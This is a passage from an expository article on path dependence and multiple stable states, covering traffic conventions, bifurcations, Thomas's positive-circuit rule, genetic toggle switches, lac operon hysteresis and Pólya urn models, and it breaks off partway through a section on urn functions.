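# Path dependence and positive feedback: how one of several stable outcomes gets selected

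## Stable states, feedback and chance

A process is path dependent when its long-run outcome depends on events along the way as well as on the rule it follows. This happens when the process could settle into any of several lasting outcomes and an early lead tends to grow (positive feedback). Economists use path dependence to explain how one product or technical standard comes to exclude its rivals. Ecologists use much the same mathematics to describe lakes that can stay either clear or murky, and neuroscientists use it to describe brain activity that switches between distinct patterns.

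In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) imagined an island where cars all arrive at about the same time. Drivers may use either side of the road and have no initial preference. The more drivers keep to one side, the more everyone else benefits from doing the same. Traffic is mixed at first, but if one side happens to get far enough ahead, the remaining drivers adopt it, and eventually all cars use the same side. Which side that will be "cannot be deduced in advance", even by someone who knows the drivers' preferences. A dog running into the road or the position of some traffic lights may decide it.

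A convention of driving on the left or on the right lasts once people have adopted it. The economist H. Peyton Young (1996) treats the choice of side in *The Economics of Convention* as a standard case of people who need to coordinate and can do so in more than one way. In a later dictionary article on social norms, Young explains that such a rule stays in force because each person prefers to follow it when they expect others to. A driver who switched sides alone would meet oncoming traffic. Small inducements to change would therefore probably fail, a condition that Arthur calls lock-in.

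Hodgson and Knudsen (2003), in *The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention*, simulated 40 drivers on a two-lane ring road divided into 100 zones, with half driving in each direction. Each driver looked ten zones ahead, took account of which side the other cars were using, and picked a side for the next step. After a collision, the program replaced both cars with new ones. A shared convention sometimes emerged, but not always, and agreement was often better when drivers also formed habits. Hodgson and Knudsen expected the winning side to depend on the starting conditions, though they were more interested in how complete and durable the agreement was. How likely all cars are to end up on one side therefore depends on how drivers respond to one another.

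### A ball, two valleys and a ridge

One picture covers most of what follows: a ball on a landscape that has two valleys with a ridge between them.

The *state* of a system is the full description of it at one moment. On the island, the state is the share of drivers who keep left, provided drivers respond only to that share. A rolling ball's state has two parts, position and velocity. *Dynamical properties and mechanisms of metastability* (Rossi, Budzinski and colleagues, 2023) explains that position alone is not enough, because a ball passing quickly through a spot will move differently afterwards from a ball at rest there. One number is simpler to work with, so suppose that thick syrup covers the landscape. The ball then creeps downhill without coasting, and its position is the whole state.

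The *rule of change* determines how the state will change next, based on the present state. For the ball in syrup, the rule is that it moves downhill, faster where the ground is steeper. An *equilibrium* is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. The ball has three equilibria, because the ground is level at the bottom of each valley and at the exact top of the ridge. The island also has three: everybody drives on the left, everybody drives on the right, or drivers are split exactly evenly, which leaves neither side with an advantage.

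An equilibrium is *stable* if small disturbances die out and *unstable* if they grow. A ball at the bottom of a valley returns after a nudge, but a ball on top of a ridge rolls away for good in the direction it was nudged. Arthur compares the undecided market to a pencil balanced on its point, which will certainly fall, though nobody can say which way.

An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, that the system approaches from all nearby starting points. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting points from which the system ends up there. For the ball in syrup, each valley bottom is an attractor, and its basin is all the ground on its side of the ridge top. The mathematician John Milnor, in *Attractor* (2006), cautions that exact definitions vary from author to author, and that the word implies no attractive force. The ball moves to the valley bottom because of the slope under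 it at each moment, not because anything at the bottom pulls it.

Friction makes the valley bottoms attractors. *Friction Causing Unpredictability* (2015) analyses the same landscape without syrup. With no friction at all, a ball released in one valley moves back and forth forever without settling. Any friction drains its energy until one valley traps it permanently. Yet if the ball starts high up, with energy to spare, it may be impossible in practice to predict which valley that will be, because starting points that lead to opposite valleys can lie very close together. A ball that can coast therefore presents some of the same difficulty as the island, even before any chance event occurs.

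### Why an unstable point lies between two stable ones

If the state is a single number and the rule of change is smooth, there must be an unstable equilibrium between any two stable ones. The ridge in the drawing represents this unstable equilibrium.

Let *x* be the state of the system and let d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*), so that *f*(*x*) is the rate at which *x* changes. The state rises where *f* is positive, falls where *f* is negative, and is in equilibrium where *f* is zero. Suppose there are two stable equilibria. Just to the right of the left-hand one, *x* must fall back toward it, so *f* is negative. Just to the left of the right-hand one, *x* must rise toward it, so *f* is positive. If *f* has no jumps, it must be zero somewhere between these two places, so another equilibrium lies there. This follows from the intermediate value theorem, which Emory University's *The Intermediate Value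 Theorem* illustrates with a knife that must cut a string if it slashes at any height between the string's two ends.

*f* is negative to the left of that crossing and positive to the right, so a state slightly to the left moves further left and a state slightly to the right moves further right. The equilibrium is therefore unstable. Math Insight's *The stability of equilibria of a differential equation* gives the usual slope test, by which an equilibrium is stable where *f* slopes downward and unstable where it slopes upward.

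The argument has limits. If *f* is zero along a whole stretch, the ground is flat and a ball there stays wherever a push leaves it. If *f* can jump, it may change sign without passing through zero, though a threshold still divides the two basins. If the state consists of two or more numbers, the ball can go around a hilltop, and the natural crossing point is a pass between the valleys, which is stable along the ridge and unstable across it.

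A model lake puts figures on the one-number case. Nolting and Abbott (2015), in *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials*, take *x* to be the concentration of phosphorus, a nutrient, in the water. With their choice of constants the rule of change is

d*x*/d*t* = 0.53 − *x* + *x*⁸/(1 + *x*⁸).

The 0.53 is phosphorus that flows in from outside. The −*x* is what the lake loses to sediment, outflow and plants. The last term is phosphorus recycled back into the water, which stays close to zero until *x* approaches 1, where it rises steeply. The total is zero at concentrations of 0.537, 0.971 and 1.491. The outer two are stable and the middle one is unstable. At *x* = 0.9 the total is about −0.07, so a lake that starts there drifts down to 0.537. At *x* = 1.0 it is about +0.03, so a lake that starts there climbs to 1.491.

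### Positive and negative feedback

Feedback occurs when a change in a quantity has effects that change the same quantity again. In *negative feedback*, the second change opposes the first. Martin's *An Introduction to Feedback* (1997) gives the example of a household thermostat. When the room cools, the thermostat switches on the furnace, which heats the radiators and warms the room again.

In *positive feedback*, a change causes further change in the same direction. Someone shouts "fire!" in a theatre, a few people panic, the sight of them alarms others, and the more people panic, the faster the panic spreads. "Positive" means only that the change reinforces itself; the result can be harmful, as it is here.

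Feedback is negative near the bottom of a valley, where a ball that strays to the right rolls back to the left. It is positive near the top of the ridge, where a ball that strays to the right moves further right. The model lake has both kinds of feedback. Loss and recycling both grow with concentration, but loss opposes a rise in concentration and recycling adds to it. Recycling responds more strongly than loss to a change in concentration near 0.971, and loss responds more strongly near the two stable concentrations. On the island, each driver who joins the left makes the left a little safer for the next driver, and this positive feedback drives the traffic away from an even split. The shift stops only because a share cannot exceed 100 percent.

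Economists call this *increasing returns*, meaning that an option's payoff rises with the number of people who have already chosen it. According to the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, Arthur based his ideas on an analogy between increasing returns in the economy and the conditions that produce positive feedback in the natural sciences. Positive feedback can create several stable states only if, over some part of the range, it is strong enough to outweigh whatever opposes it.

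### Random fluctuations

The rule of change never covers everything that happens to a system. A *random fluctuation* is a change in the state that the rule leaves out, though it may still have a cause. Arthur defined his "historical small events" as events or conditions outside the knowledge of the observer, and he held that somebody with infinitely detailed knowledge of the island could presumably work out the winning side beforehand. The dog had some reason to run into the road, but a person trying to predict the traffic without knowing that reason has to treat it as chance.

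The effect of a fluctuation depends on where the system is when it occurs, and near an unstable state even a tiny early fluctuation can decide the outcome. In the model lake, a small deviation from the unstable concentration of 0.971 doubles about every 0.67 units of the model's time, based on the growth rate of 1.032 that Nolting and Abbott calculate. After ten doublings, a deviation of 0.0001 has grown to about 0.1, and its direction has determined which of the two stable concentrations the lake will reach.

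Near a valley bottom, the same rule makes a deviation shrink. Over the same time, about 6.7 units, a deviation of 0.1 from the low concentration shrinks to roughly one four-hundredth of its size. To move the lake out of that valley, fluctuations would have to raise the concentration from 0.537 past 0.971 while the rule keeps pulling it back down. Rossi and colleagues describe the ball's version of this with a small demon that kicks the ball in random directions and with random strength. The ball usually rolls back before the next kick can add to the last, so it gets over the top only after a lucky succession of uphill kicks. The weaker the kicks are, the longer this takes on average.

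"Hardly at all" therefore applies to small fluctuations in deep valleys. When Nolting and Abbott simulated the lake with fairly strong random variation in the inflow, it moved back and forth between its two states and spent more of its time in the high one. Their figures also show that a state can recover quickly from small disturbances and still be the easier one to leave. The low state recovers from a tiny push faster than the high state (at a rate of 0.899 against 0.797), but its valley is shallower, with a climb to the ridge of 0.036 compared with 0.047 from the high state, on their height scale.

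### Three questions

Any process with several stable outcomes raises three questions. Why does it have more than one, when many processes equally subject to chance have only one? What determines which outcome occurs, and does that outcome last? How can we tell that another outcome was possible?

The island shows why that last question is awkward. Its inhabitants see only one *run*, a complete history of the process from its start. They can watch the traffic settle on one side of the road, and could naturally conclude that this side had some advantage. Arthur says this would be a mistake, but they couldn't discover it from their own roads. They would need to see a second island, with the same rule and the same start, where the traffic had settled on the other side.

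## Why several stable outcomes require positive feedback

A system can have several separate stable states only if its feedback is positive somewhere in its range. Exposure to chance is not enough, since some processes with only one stable outcome are just as exposed to chance as those with several. The requirement for positive feedback is easy to prove when one number describes the whole system, but much harder when the system has many interacting parts, and a general proof came only in 2003.

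### How one stable state becomes two

A short equation is enough to show the change from one stable state to two:

d*x*/d*t* = *rx* − *x*³.

Here *x* is the state, which may be positive or negative, and *r* is a fixed number that sets the strength and direction of the feedback near zero. The term *rx* pushes *x* away from zero if *r* is positive and pulls it back toward zero if *r* is negative. The term −*x*³ always pulls *x* toward zero, weakly when *x* is near zero and strongly when it is far away.

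The rate of change, *rx* − *x*³, is zero at *x* = 0 and wherever *x*² = *r*. Its slope is *r* − 3*x*², and an equilibrium is stable where that slope is negative. When *r* is below zero, *x* = 0 is the only equilibrium, and it is stable because the slope there is *r*. When *r* is above zero, *x* = 0 is unstable, and there are two new equilibria at √*r* and −√*r*, both stable because the slope there is −2*r*. With *r* = 4, every starting value above zero leads to 2, and every starting value below zero leads to −2.

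A *bifurcation* is a change in the number or stability of a system's equilibria when a parameter, such as *r*, passes a critical value. This one is called a pitchfork bifurcation because, in a plot of the equilibria against *r*, a single line splits into three prongs. On the landscape, the floor of the single valley flattens as *r* rises to zero, then becomes a ridge between two new valleys. Recovery from a disturbance becomes very slow near the critical value. At *r* = −1 a deviation of 0.1 halves in about 0.7 units of time, but at *r* = 0 it takes 150 units. Just past the critical value the two new states are close together (at *r* = 0.01 they lie at 0.1 and −0.1), and random fluctuations determine which one a system resting at zero will reach.

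If a smooth rule determines how a single number *x* changes, *x* can have several stable equilibria only if there is positive feedback. An unstable equilibrium always lies between two stable ones. At that point, an increase in *x* raises its rate of change, which is positive feedback.

### Circuits among several quantities

Biologists needed to extend this requirement to systems with many interacting quantities. Baudier, Fages and Soliman (2018), in *Graphical Requirements for Multistationarity in Reaction Networks and their Verification in BioModels*, trace the problem to the late 1940s, when Max Delbrück tried to explain how cells with identical DNA can become different types. He suggested each type could be a distinct steady state of the same gene network. Around 1980, the biologist René Thomas conjectured that a network can have several steady states only if it contains a positive feedback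 loop.

To make the conjecture precise, let the state consist of *n* quantities *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, and let *f*ᵢ be the rate at which *x*ᵢ changes. The *interaction graph* at a given state has an arrow from *x*ⱼ to *x*ᵢ if a small increase in *x*ⱼ alters *f*ᵢ. The arrow is positive if the increase raises *f*ᵢ and negative if it lowers it. An arrow may lead from a quantity back to itself, and the signs can differ from one state to another. Each arrow's sign is the sign of the partial derivative ∂*f*ᵢ/∂*x*ⱼ, and these derivatives form a square table called the Jacobian matrix.

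A *circuit* is a closed path along the arrows that visits no quantity twice. Its sign is the product of the signs of its arrows, so a circuit is positive if it contains an even number of minus signs (or none). *Differential and graphical approaches to multistability theory for chemical reaction networks* (Lipson, 2018) gives an example with three substances. If A lowers B, B lowers C and C lowers A, a rise in A reduces B, which lets C increase, which reduces A. This circuit is negative. If one of the three arrows is plus instead, the circuit is positive, and a rise in A leads to a further rise in A.

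Positive feedback can therefore arise without anything promoting itself directly. Two quantities that hold each other back form a positive circuit, because two minus signs multiply to a plus. The island's traffic also fits this description, since drivers on each side of the road deter others from using the opposite side.

Soulé (2003), in *Graphic requirements for multistationarity*, proved a version of Thomas's rule. It assumes that the rule of change is differentiable and that the set of allowed states is a product of open intervals, meaning that each quantity ranges over an interval without its end points. If such a system has at least two nondegenerate equilibria, its interaction graph contains a positive circuit at some allowed state.

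*Nondegenerate* means the determinant of the Jacobian matrix is not zero at the equilibrium. With one quantity, this means the slope is not zero. The equilibria need not be stable, so two stable states are a special case of the theorem. The positive circuit may occur at a state that is not an equilibrium, just as the upward slope between two valleys lies away from the valley bottoms. Several mathematicians had already proved the rule under extra assumptions, for example that the signs of the arrows never change.

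### Why the theorem holds

Soulé's proof starts from the opposite assumption, that no state has a positive circuit. For two quantities *x* and *y* with rates of change *f* and *g*, this means neither quantity reinforces itself, so ∂*f*/∂*x* and ∂*g*/∂*y* are zero or negative and their product is zero or positive. The circuit between *x* and *y* isn't positive either, so the product of ∂*f*/∂*y* and ∂*g*/∂*x* is zero or negative. The determinant of the Jacobian matrix is the first product minus the second, so it can't be negative.

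With more quantities, each term of the determinant is still a product around circuits that have no quantity in common. If there are no positive circuits, the determinant of the matrix with all its signs reversed is never negative. The same holds for every smaller matrix that keeps only some of the quantities and the arrows among them.

The next step uses a theorem from economics, which David Gale and Hukukane Nikaido proved while studying when the prices of goods determine the prices of the labour and other inputs used to make them. If all these determinants, large and small, are strictly positive throughout a product of intervals, then the map is *one-to-one*, meaning that no two states give the same value. Soulé's determinants might be zero, so he considered −*F*(*x*) + *λx*, where *F* is the full list of rates and *λ* is any positive number. The added term makes every determinant strictly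 positive, so the new map is one-to-one however small *λ* is.

Suppose *F* had two nondegenerate equilibria. A small enough adjustment can shift a nondegenerate equilibrium but cannot remove it. For a small enough *λ*, the adjusted map would therefore be zero at two different states, which is impossible for a one-to-one map.

The smaller determinants matter as well as the full one. Lipson repeats Gale and Nikaido's example with the components e²ˣ − *y*² + 3 and 4e²ˣ*y* − *y*³. The full determinant is positive everywhere, yet both components are zero at (0, 2) and (0, −2). One of the smaller determinants, 4e²ˣ − 3*y*², becomes negative when *y* is large enough, so the Gale–Nikaido theorem does not apply.

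### When the conditions fail

Soulé gave a counterexample for each of two conditions, the first of which is nondegeneracy. Let d*x*/d*t* = −*xy*² and d*y*/d*t* = −*y*. The only circuits are the arrows from each quantity to itself, and neither is ever positive. Yet every point on the line *y* = 0 is an equilibrium. As *y* dies away, *x* shrinks by a factor that depends on the starting value of *y* and then levels off, so the final state depends on the start although nothing in the system reinforces itself. The common summary that *F* itself must be one-to-one when there are no positive circuits is therefore slightly too strong. Path dependence in a broad sense can occur without increasing returns, but a smooth system of this kind needs a positive circuit to have two separate equilibria that each attract all nearby states.

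The second counterexample concerns the boundary. Allow only *x* ≥ 0 and *y* ≥ 0, with the end points included, and let

d*x*/d*t* = (*y* − 2)² − *x*² − 1,  d*y*/d*t* = 4*x* − 2*xy*.

(The printed formula has 4*xy*, but the matrix Soulé derives from it requires 2*xy*.) The arrow from *x* to itself has the value −2*x*, which is never positive in the allowed region, and the circuit between *x* and *y* is never positive either. Even so, (0, 1) and (0, 3) are both nondegenerate equilibria. Both lie on the edge *x* = 0, beyond which the arrow from *x* to itself would be positive. The example would be a poor model of concentrations, because on the edge between the two equilibria the rule makes *x* fall below zero.

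This exception matters less for biology than it may seem, because proteins decay and biologists often leave decay out when they draw a network. Soulé showed that if every quantity decays and the graph omits the decay, two equilibria imply a positive circuit even when the region includes its boundary. The theorem assumes that concentrations vary smoothly and without randomness. *Mathematical approaches to differentiation and gene regulation* extends Thomas's rule to five types of gene-network model, but leaves open whether the rule holds when gene regulation is random.

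### Two genes that repress each other

The converse of the theorem is false: a system can contain a positive circuit and still have only one stable state. Two genes that switch each other off illustrate this. Let *u* and *v* be the concentrations of the proteins that the genes produce, and let

d*u*/d*t* = *a*/(1 + *v*ⁿ) − *u*,  d*v*/d*t* = *a*/(1 + *u*ⁿ) − *v*.

The number *a* is the rate of production when the other protein is absent. The exponent *n* describes how sharply production falls as the other protein accumulates, and it exceeds 1 when several molecules of that protein act together (cooperativity). The last term in each equation is the rate of loss through breakdown and through dilution as the cell grows. Each protein lowers the production of the other, so the feedback circuit between them is positive whenever *a* and *n* are positive.

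When *n* = 1, *u*(1 + *v*) = *a* and *v*(1 + *u*) = *a* at equilibrium. Subtracting one equation from the other gives *u* = *v*, so *u*² + *u* = *a*, which has only one positive solution. So no value of *a*, however large, produces a second stable state.

Now let *n* = 2. The same subtraction gives (*u* − *v*)(1 − *uv*) = 0, so either *u* = *v* again or *uv* = 1. Putting *uv* = 1 back into the equations gives *u* + *v* = *a*. Two numbers with product 1 and sum *a* are real and different only if *a* is greater than 2. For *a* = 10 they are about 9.90 and 0.10, so one protein is abundant and the other nearly absent. The equal state, at *u* = *v* = 2, still exists but is unstable, and whichever protein starts ahead ends up abundant.

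The strength of the circuit accounts for the difference. If *u* is held slightly above its equilibrium value and *v* adjusts, the new value of *v* determines the level to which *u* would move in response. The circuit's gain is that level's deviation from equilibrium divided by the original deviation of *u*. In this system, a gain above 1 makes the equilibrium unstable.

| *n* | *a* | Equilibrium (*u*, *v*) | Gain | Stable? |
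|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | (2.70, 2.70) | 0.53 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | (0.68, 0.68) | 0.40 | yes |
| 2 | 10 | (2, 2) | 2.56 | no |
| 2 | 10 | (9.90, 0.10) and the reverse | 0.04 | yes |

With *n* = 1 the gain at equilibrium is (*u*/(1 + *u*))², which never reaches 1. With *n* = 2 it reaches 1 at *a* = 2, where the equal state splits. Beyond that point the two proteins differ by √(*a*² − 4), which grows from zero like √*r* in the first equation. *Mathematics of the Genome* (Rajapakse and Smale, 2015) proves where bifurcations of this kind occur in the two-gene circuit.

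Positive circuits are so common in chemistry that Thomas's rule by itself rarely rules out several steady states. Baudier and colleagues point out that any reaction between two substances creates a positive circuit, since each substance uses up the other, and that any reversible reaction does too. They therefore tested a stricter condition, which among other things excludes circuits that use the same reaction twice. It ruled out several steady states in 160 of 506 published models of biochemical networks and was inconclusive for the other 346.

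A positive circuit can also fail to produce several stable states because something else in the system overrides it. Kaufman and Soulé (2019), in *On the multistationarity of chemical reaction networks*, consider a substance C that speeds up its own production from a raw material A. The system can have two stable states if some A is lost without becoming C. If none is lost this way, the system has only one steady state, even though C still promotes its own production. All the A that flows in must eventually become C, so the supply rate alone determines how much C there is.

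### The switch in the laboratory

In *Construction of a genetic toggle switch in Escherichia coli*, Gardner, Cantor and Collins (2000) built the two-gene circuit inside living bacteria. They placed two genes for repressor proteins on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, so that each protein blocked the production of the other. A gene for a green fluorescent protein was active in only one of the two expected states, which they called the high state. They chose this design over a single gene that activates itself, which they expected to be less robust and harder to tune.

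They made six versions that differed in one of the repressors and in how efficiently the cell produced it. They grew the bacteria for six hours with IPTG, a chemical that disables one of the repressors, and all six versions turned green. Five hours after they washed the IPTG out, five versions were still green, but the sixth had gone dark, as had a control plasmid without the mutual repression. They then disabled the other repressor for seven hours, with heat or a second chemical, and the green fluorescence stopped. After another five and a half hours under normal conditions, the five working versions were still dark.

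In a longer test, Gardner and colleagues split one culture in two and gave one half IPTG for six hours. They then grew both halves without IPTG for 22 hours. The treated half stayed in the high state and the untreated half in the low state, although the cells had the same DNA and were now growing in the same medium.

The sixth version had the same arrangement of genes as the others and therefore the same positive circuit. Gardner and colleagues think it failed because one of its repressors was less effective, which left the two sides out of balance. In their equations, each gene has its own production rate and exponent, and two stable states require roughly balanced rates and at least one exponent greater than 1. They fitted exponents of 2.5 and 1 for a working version.

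### Hysteresis in the lac operon

*Escherichia coli* also has a natural switch of this kind, the *lac* operon, a group of three genes used to take in and digest lactose. One of the genes produces permease, a protein that brings lactose and similar molecules into the cell. A repressor normally keeps all three genes almost silent. Experimenters often replace lactose with TMG, a similar molecule that the cell takes in but cannot digest. Permease raises the amount of TMG inside the cell, TMG disables the repressor, and the repressor lowers the production of permease. Because two of these three effects are inhibitory, the feedback is positive, and an increase in permease leads to the production of more permease.

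According to *Tunable recombinant protein expression in E. coli*, Novick and Weiner studied this system in 1957 and found that a culture whose output seemed to rise gradually could be a mixture of fully active and inactive cells. *Transcriptional Infidelity Promotes Heritable Phenotypic Change in a Bistable Gene Network* (Gordon, Halliday and colleagues, 2009) describes Novick and Weiner's idea of a "maintenance" concentration, at which cells that already have permease take in enough TMG to stay active and cells without permease stay inactive.

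Ozbudak, Thattai and colleagues (2004), in *Multistability in the lactose utilization network of Escherichia coli*, measured the effect in single cells. They inserted a gene for green fluorescence that switched on together with the *lac* genes. One group of cells began fully active, after a night in a high concentration of TMG, and another began inactive. They grew both groups for 20 hours at a range of TMG concentrations and measured about 1,000 cells in each sample. Below 3 micromolar nearly all cells were inactive, and above 30 micromolar nearly all were active, whatever their past. Between these limits, cells kept the state they had started in. Active cells were over a hundred times brighter than inactive ones, and individual cells did not settle at intermediate levels.

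This is *hysteresis*: the state of the system under given conditions depends on the direction from which it reached them. A small change to the first equation shows how it arises. Fix *r* at 3 and add an outside push *h*, which plays the part of the TMG:

d*x*/d*t* = *h* + 3*x* − *x*³.

When *h* is −3, the system has one stable state, a low one. As *h* rises slowly, a high stable state appears at *h* = −2, but the system remains in the low one, which still exists. At *h* = 2 the low state has risen to *x* = −1, where it meets the unstable state, and both vanish. The system then jumps to *x* = 2. If *h* now falls, the system stays in the high state until *h* = −2, and only then drops. At *h* = 0, *x* is therefore about −1.73 when *h* is rising and 1.73 when *h* is falling. The jump is also a bifurcation, but here a stable state disappears, whereas in the pitchfork it splits. Chance has little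 effect on which state the system is in, because past conditions have already determined it. Chance matters mostly near the limits of the range where both states exist, where Ozbudak and colleagues found growing numbers of cells that had switched early. Well inside that range, switching is much rarer. Gordon and colleagues found that only 0.3 percent of inactive cells had become active after 42 hours at 6 micromolar.

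The range of TMG concentrations that allows two stable states depends on how fast the cells grow. For cells that double every one to two hours, *Growth rate controls the sensitivity of gene regulatory circuits* puts the unstable state between inactive and active at a few hundred molecules of the *lac* proteins. If the same cells stop growing, they no longer dilute their proteins, and the model predicts that they will always become active at the same TMG concentration. It is less clear that the switch works this way on natural food. According to *Bistability of the lac operon during growth of Escherichia coli on lactose* (2007), early studies found two states in cells growing on lactose and glucose together, but later work with fluorescent cells did not, and neither found them on lactose alone.

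Ozbudak and colleagues also weakened the feedback without changing its sign. In normal cells, production is about 170 times as high with the repressor disabled as with it fully active. Their model predicted that the two states would merge once this ratio fell below 9. To lower it, they gave the bacteria extra pieces of DNA that bound some of the repressor, keeping it away from the *lac* genes. With about four extra copies per cell, the ratio fell to 50, and the cells still jumped between two states and showed hysteresis. With about 25 copies, it fell to 5. The cells still had the same positive feedback circuit, but their fluorescence now rose continuously with the concentration of TMG.

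## Urn models: how early draws settle the final share

Bacteria with a working switch stay active or inactive because feedback corrects small disturbances. Early events can also have lasting effects without such correction. If a total only grows, each new arrival changes the proportions less than the one before, so events near the start have the most influence. Mathematicians study this with models of urns filled with coloured balls, which are simple enough that they can calculate the exact probability of every possible history. In these models, a share can settle even without feedback that corrects disturbances.

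### Pólya's urn

An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, a ball is drawn at random and returned with another ball of the same colour. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, traces this model to Eggenberger and George Pólya in 1923. Pólya used it to describe, among other things, the spread of infectious disease, in which each case makes further cases more likely.

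Suppose the first three draws include two reds and one blue. They can come in three orders:

| Order of draws | Probability |
|---|---|
| red, red, blue | 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 |
| red, blue, red | 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12 |
| blue, red, red | 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12 |

The probability of drawing two reds and one blue is the same in any order. The urn holds 2, 3 and 4 balls at the three draws whatever colours come up, so the denominators don't change. The numerators are always 1 for the first red draw, 2 for the second red draw and 1 for the blue draw.

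The same reasoning covers longer sequences. A particular sequence of *n* draws with *k* reds has probability

*k*! (*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!,

where *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. The number of different orders in which *k* reds can occur among *n* draws is *n*!/(*k*! (*n* − *k*)!). Multiplying the two gives *n*!/(*n* + 1)!, which is 1/(*n* + 1). The number *k* has cancelled, so every count of reds from 0 to *n* is equally likely. After 100 draws, 50 reds and no reds at all each have probability 1/101. For 100 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of exactly 50 heads is about 8 percent, and the chance of no heads is less than one in 10³⁰.

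The share of red also settles down. Suppose the urn holds *N* balls, a share *x* of them red. With probability *x* the next draw is red and the share rises by (1 − *x*)/(*N* + 1). With probability 1 − *x* the draw is blue and the share falls by *x*/(*N* + 1). Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel, so the expected share after the next draw equals the present share. Probabilists call such a process a martingale, and a martingale that stays between fixed bounds converges with probability 1. Because all possible counts of red are equally likely at every stage, the limit is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For example, the final share of red has a 10 percent chance of lying between 20 and 30 percent and the same chance of lying between 90 and 100 percent.

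Pemantle remarks that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation of this "random limit". If two people start with identical urns and keep drawing for a year, the share of red balls in each urn will almost stop changing, but one may have 12 percent red and the other 71 percent. *Pólya Thresholds Graphs* (2026) classifies the draws as non-ergodic because the long-run frequency of red differs from run to run.

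Changing the starting numbers changes the spread of final shares. With *a* red and *b* blue balls at the start, the final share of red follows a beta distribution with density proportional to *x*^(*a*−1) (1 − *x*)^(*b*−1). If the urn starts with five of each colour, about two thirds of runs end between 35 and 65 percent red.

### How fast the possibilities close

When the urn holds *N* balls, the next draw changes the share by an amount whose variance is *x*(1 − *x*)/(*N* + 1)². Adding up the contributions of all the draws still to come gives *x*(1 − *x*)/(*N* + 1). The standard deviation of the final share, judged from the present one, is therefore

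√(*x*(1 − *x*)/(*N* + 1)).

If an urn starts with one ball of each colour, the variance of either colour's final share is 1/12. Once the urn holds *N* balls, the remaining variance, averaged over all runs, is 1/(6*N*), or 2/*N* of the initial value.

| Balls in the urn | Standard deviation of the final share, from an even split | Part of the original variance still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 100% |
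| 10 | 0.15 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.2% |

The first draw accounts for a third of the variance in the final share, and the first eight together account for 80 percent, even though the draws continue forever.

The lead can also be decided early. *First to reach n game* (2025) uses the fact that the draws have exactly the same probabilities as tosses of a biased coin whose bias was picked at random beforehand. Suppose the first draw is red, so red leads by two balls to one. If red's final share *x* is above one half, the chance that blue never draws level is 1 − (1 − *x*)/*x*, a standard result about random walks. Averaging over the possible final shares, which have density 2*x* after a red first draw, gives exactly one half. The colour drawn first therefore stays ahead forever in half of all runs. *A note on Pólya urns* (2025) proves more generally that the eventual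 winner may lead all the time, even if the rule adds more balls for one colour than for the other.

The remaining runs can stay close for a very long time. Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes*, studied the time of the last tie, after which one colour leads for good. In Pólya's urn that time is always finite, but its average is infinite. The chance of a tie later than draw *t* falls in proportion to 1/√*t*, so waiting a hundred times longer makes a later tie only ten times less likely.

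### No share is preferred

In Pólya's urn, a colour with 60 percent of the balls receives, on average, 60 percent of the new ones, so its lead in balls grows while its expected share stays at 60 percent. The urn is therefore not a model of one option taking over, although popular accounts often treat it as one and summarise it as "the rich get richer".

In the landscape picture, the ground is flat. Every share is an equilibrium, but none is stable or unstable, because a disturbance neither dies out nor grows. Adding ten red balls to an urn that holds 50 red and 50 blue raises both the current share of red and its expected final share from 50 to 54.5 percent. Later draws would tend to undo this push in a valley and enlarge it on a ridge.

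Nakayama and Mori (2020), in *Universal function of the non-equilibrium phase transition of nonlinear Pólya urn*, measure how long the first draw's influence lasts. They compare the probability of red on a later draw when the first draw was red with the probability when it was not. In Pólya's urn, starting with one ball of each colour, these probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3 for every later draw, so the difference stays exactly 1/3.

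The share settles because each added ball changes it less as the urn grows. Removing a random ball after each addition, to keep the total at 100, would make the share wander until one colour disappeared. Because the share settles only through growth, Pólya's urn is a poor illustration of several *stable* outcomes, although it illustrates path dependence very well.

Adding more balls at a time can make the flat urn look as if it had preferred outcomes. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and gains ten balls of the drawn colour after each draw, the formula in *Pólya Thresholds Graphs* gives a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.1. About three quarters of runs then end with one colour above 95 percent, compared with a tenth of runs when one ball is added. The expected change in the share is still zero everywhere, so nothing pulls the urn toward the extremes. Runs end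 there because the early draws add many balls relative to the urn's contents, which moves the share a long way before it settles.

Small changes to the rule in Pólya's urn can also change the outcome. Bernard Friedman studied a version in which each draw adds balls of both colours. David Freedman proved that even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other, the share of each colour converges to one half with probability one. When the share of red is *x*, the average share of red among the added balls is (1 + 999*x*)/1001. This is slightly more than *x* when *x* is below one half and slightly less when it is above, so the share tends weakly toward one half, its only stable value.

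The theorem concerns an urn that grows without limit. Here the expected distance from one half shrinks in proportion to *N* raised to the power −2/1001, so the urn would have to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰ to halve that distance. But in any urn that could exist, the share would stay where the early draws had left it.

Suppose each red ball is 1 percent more likely to be drawn than each blue ball. Jiang and colleagues note that with linear feedback, red is certain to take a permanent lead, and its share eventually approaches 100 percent. But the ratio of blue to red balls falls so slowly that halving it requires the number of blue balls to grow by a factor of about 10³⁰. In practice, a nearly linear urn therefore still reflects its early draws, whatever its mathematical limit.

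### Urn functions

Pólya's rule is a special case of a more general urn model, in which the probability that the next ball added is red is *f*(*x*), where *x* is the current share of red and *f* is the *urn function*. Hill, Lane and Sudderth introduced this model in 1980. Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski took it up in 1983 and later used it to study how individual choices produce large-scale economic patterns. In *On "Badly Behaved" Dynamics* (1994), Dosi and Kaniovski explain that economists can use *f* to summarise how buyers respond to earlier buyers' choices, and that different responses produce different long-run markets.

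If the urn holds *N* balls, the expected change in the share at the next draw is

(*f*(*x*) − *x*)/(*N* + 1).

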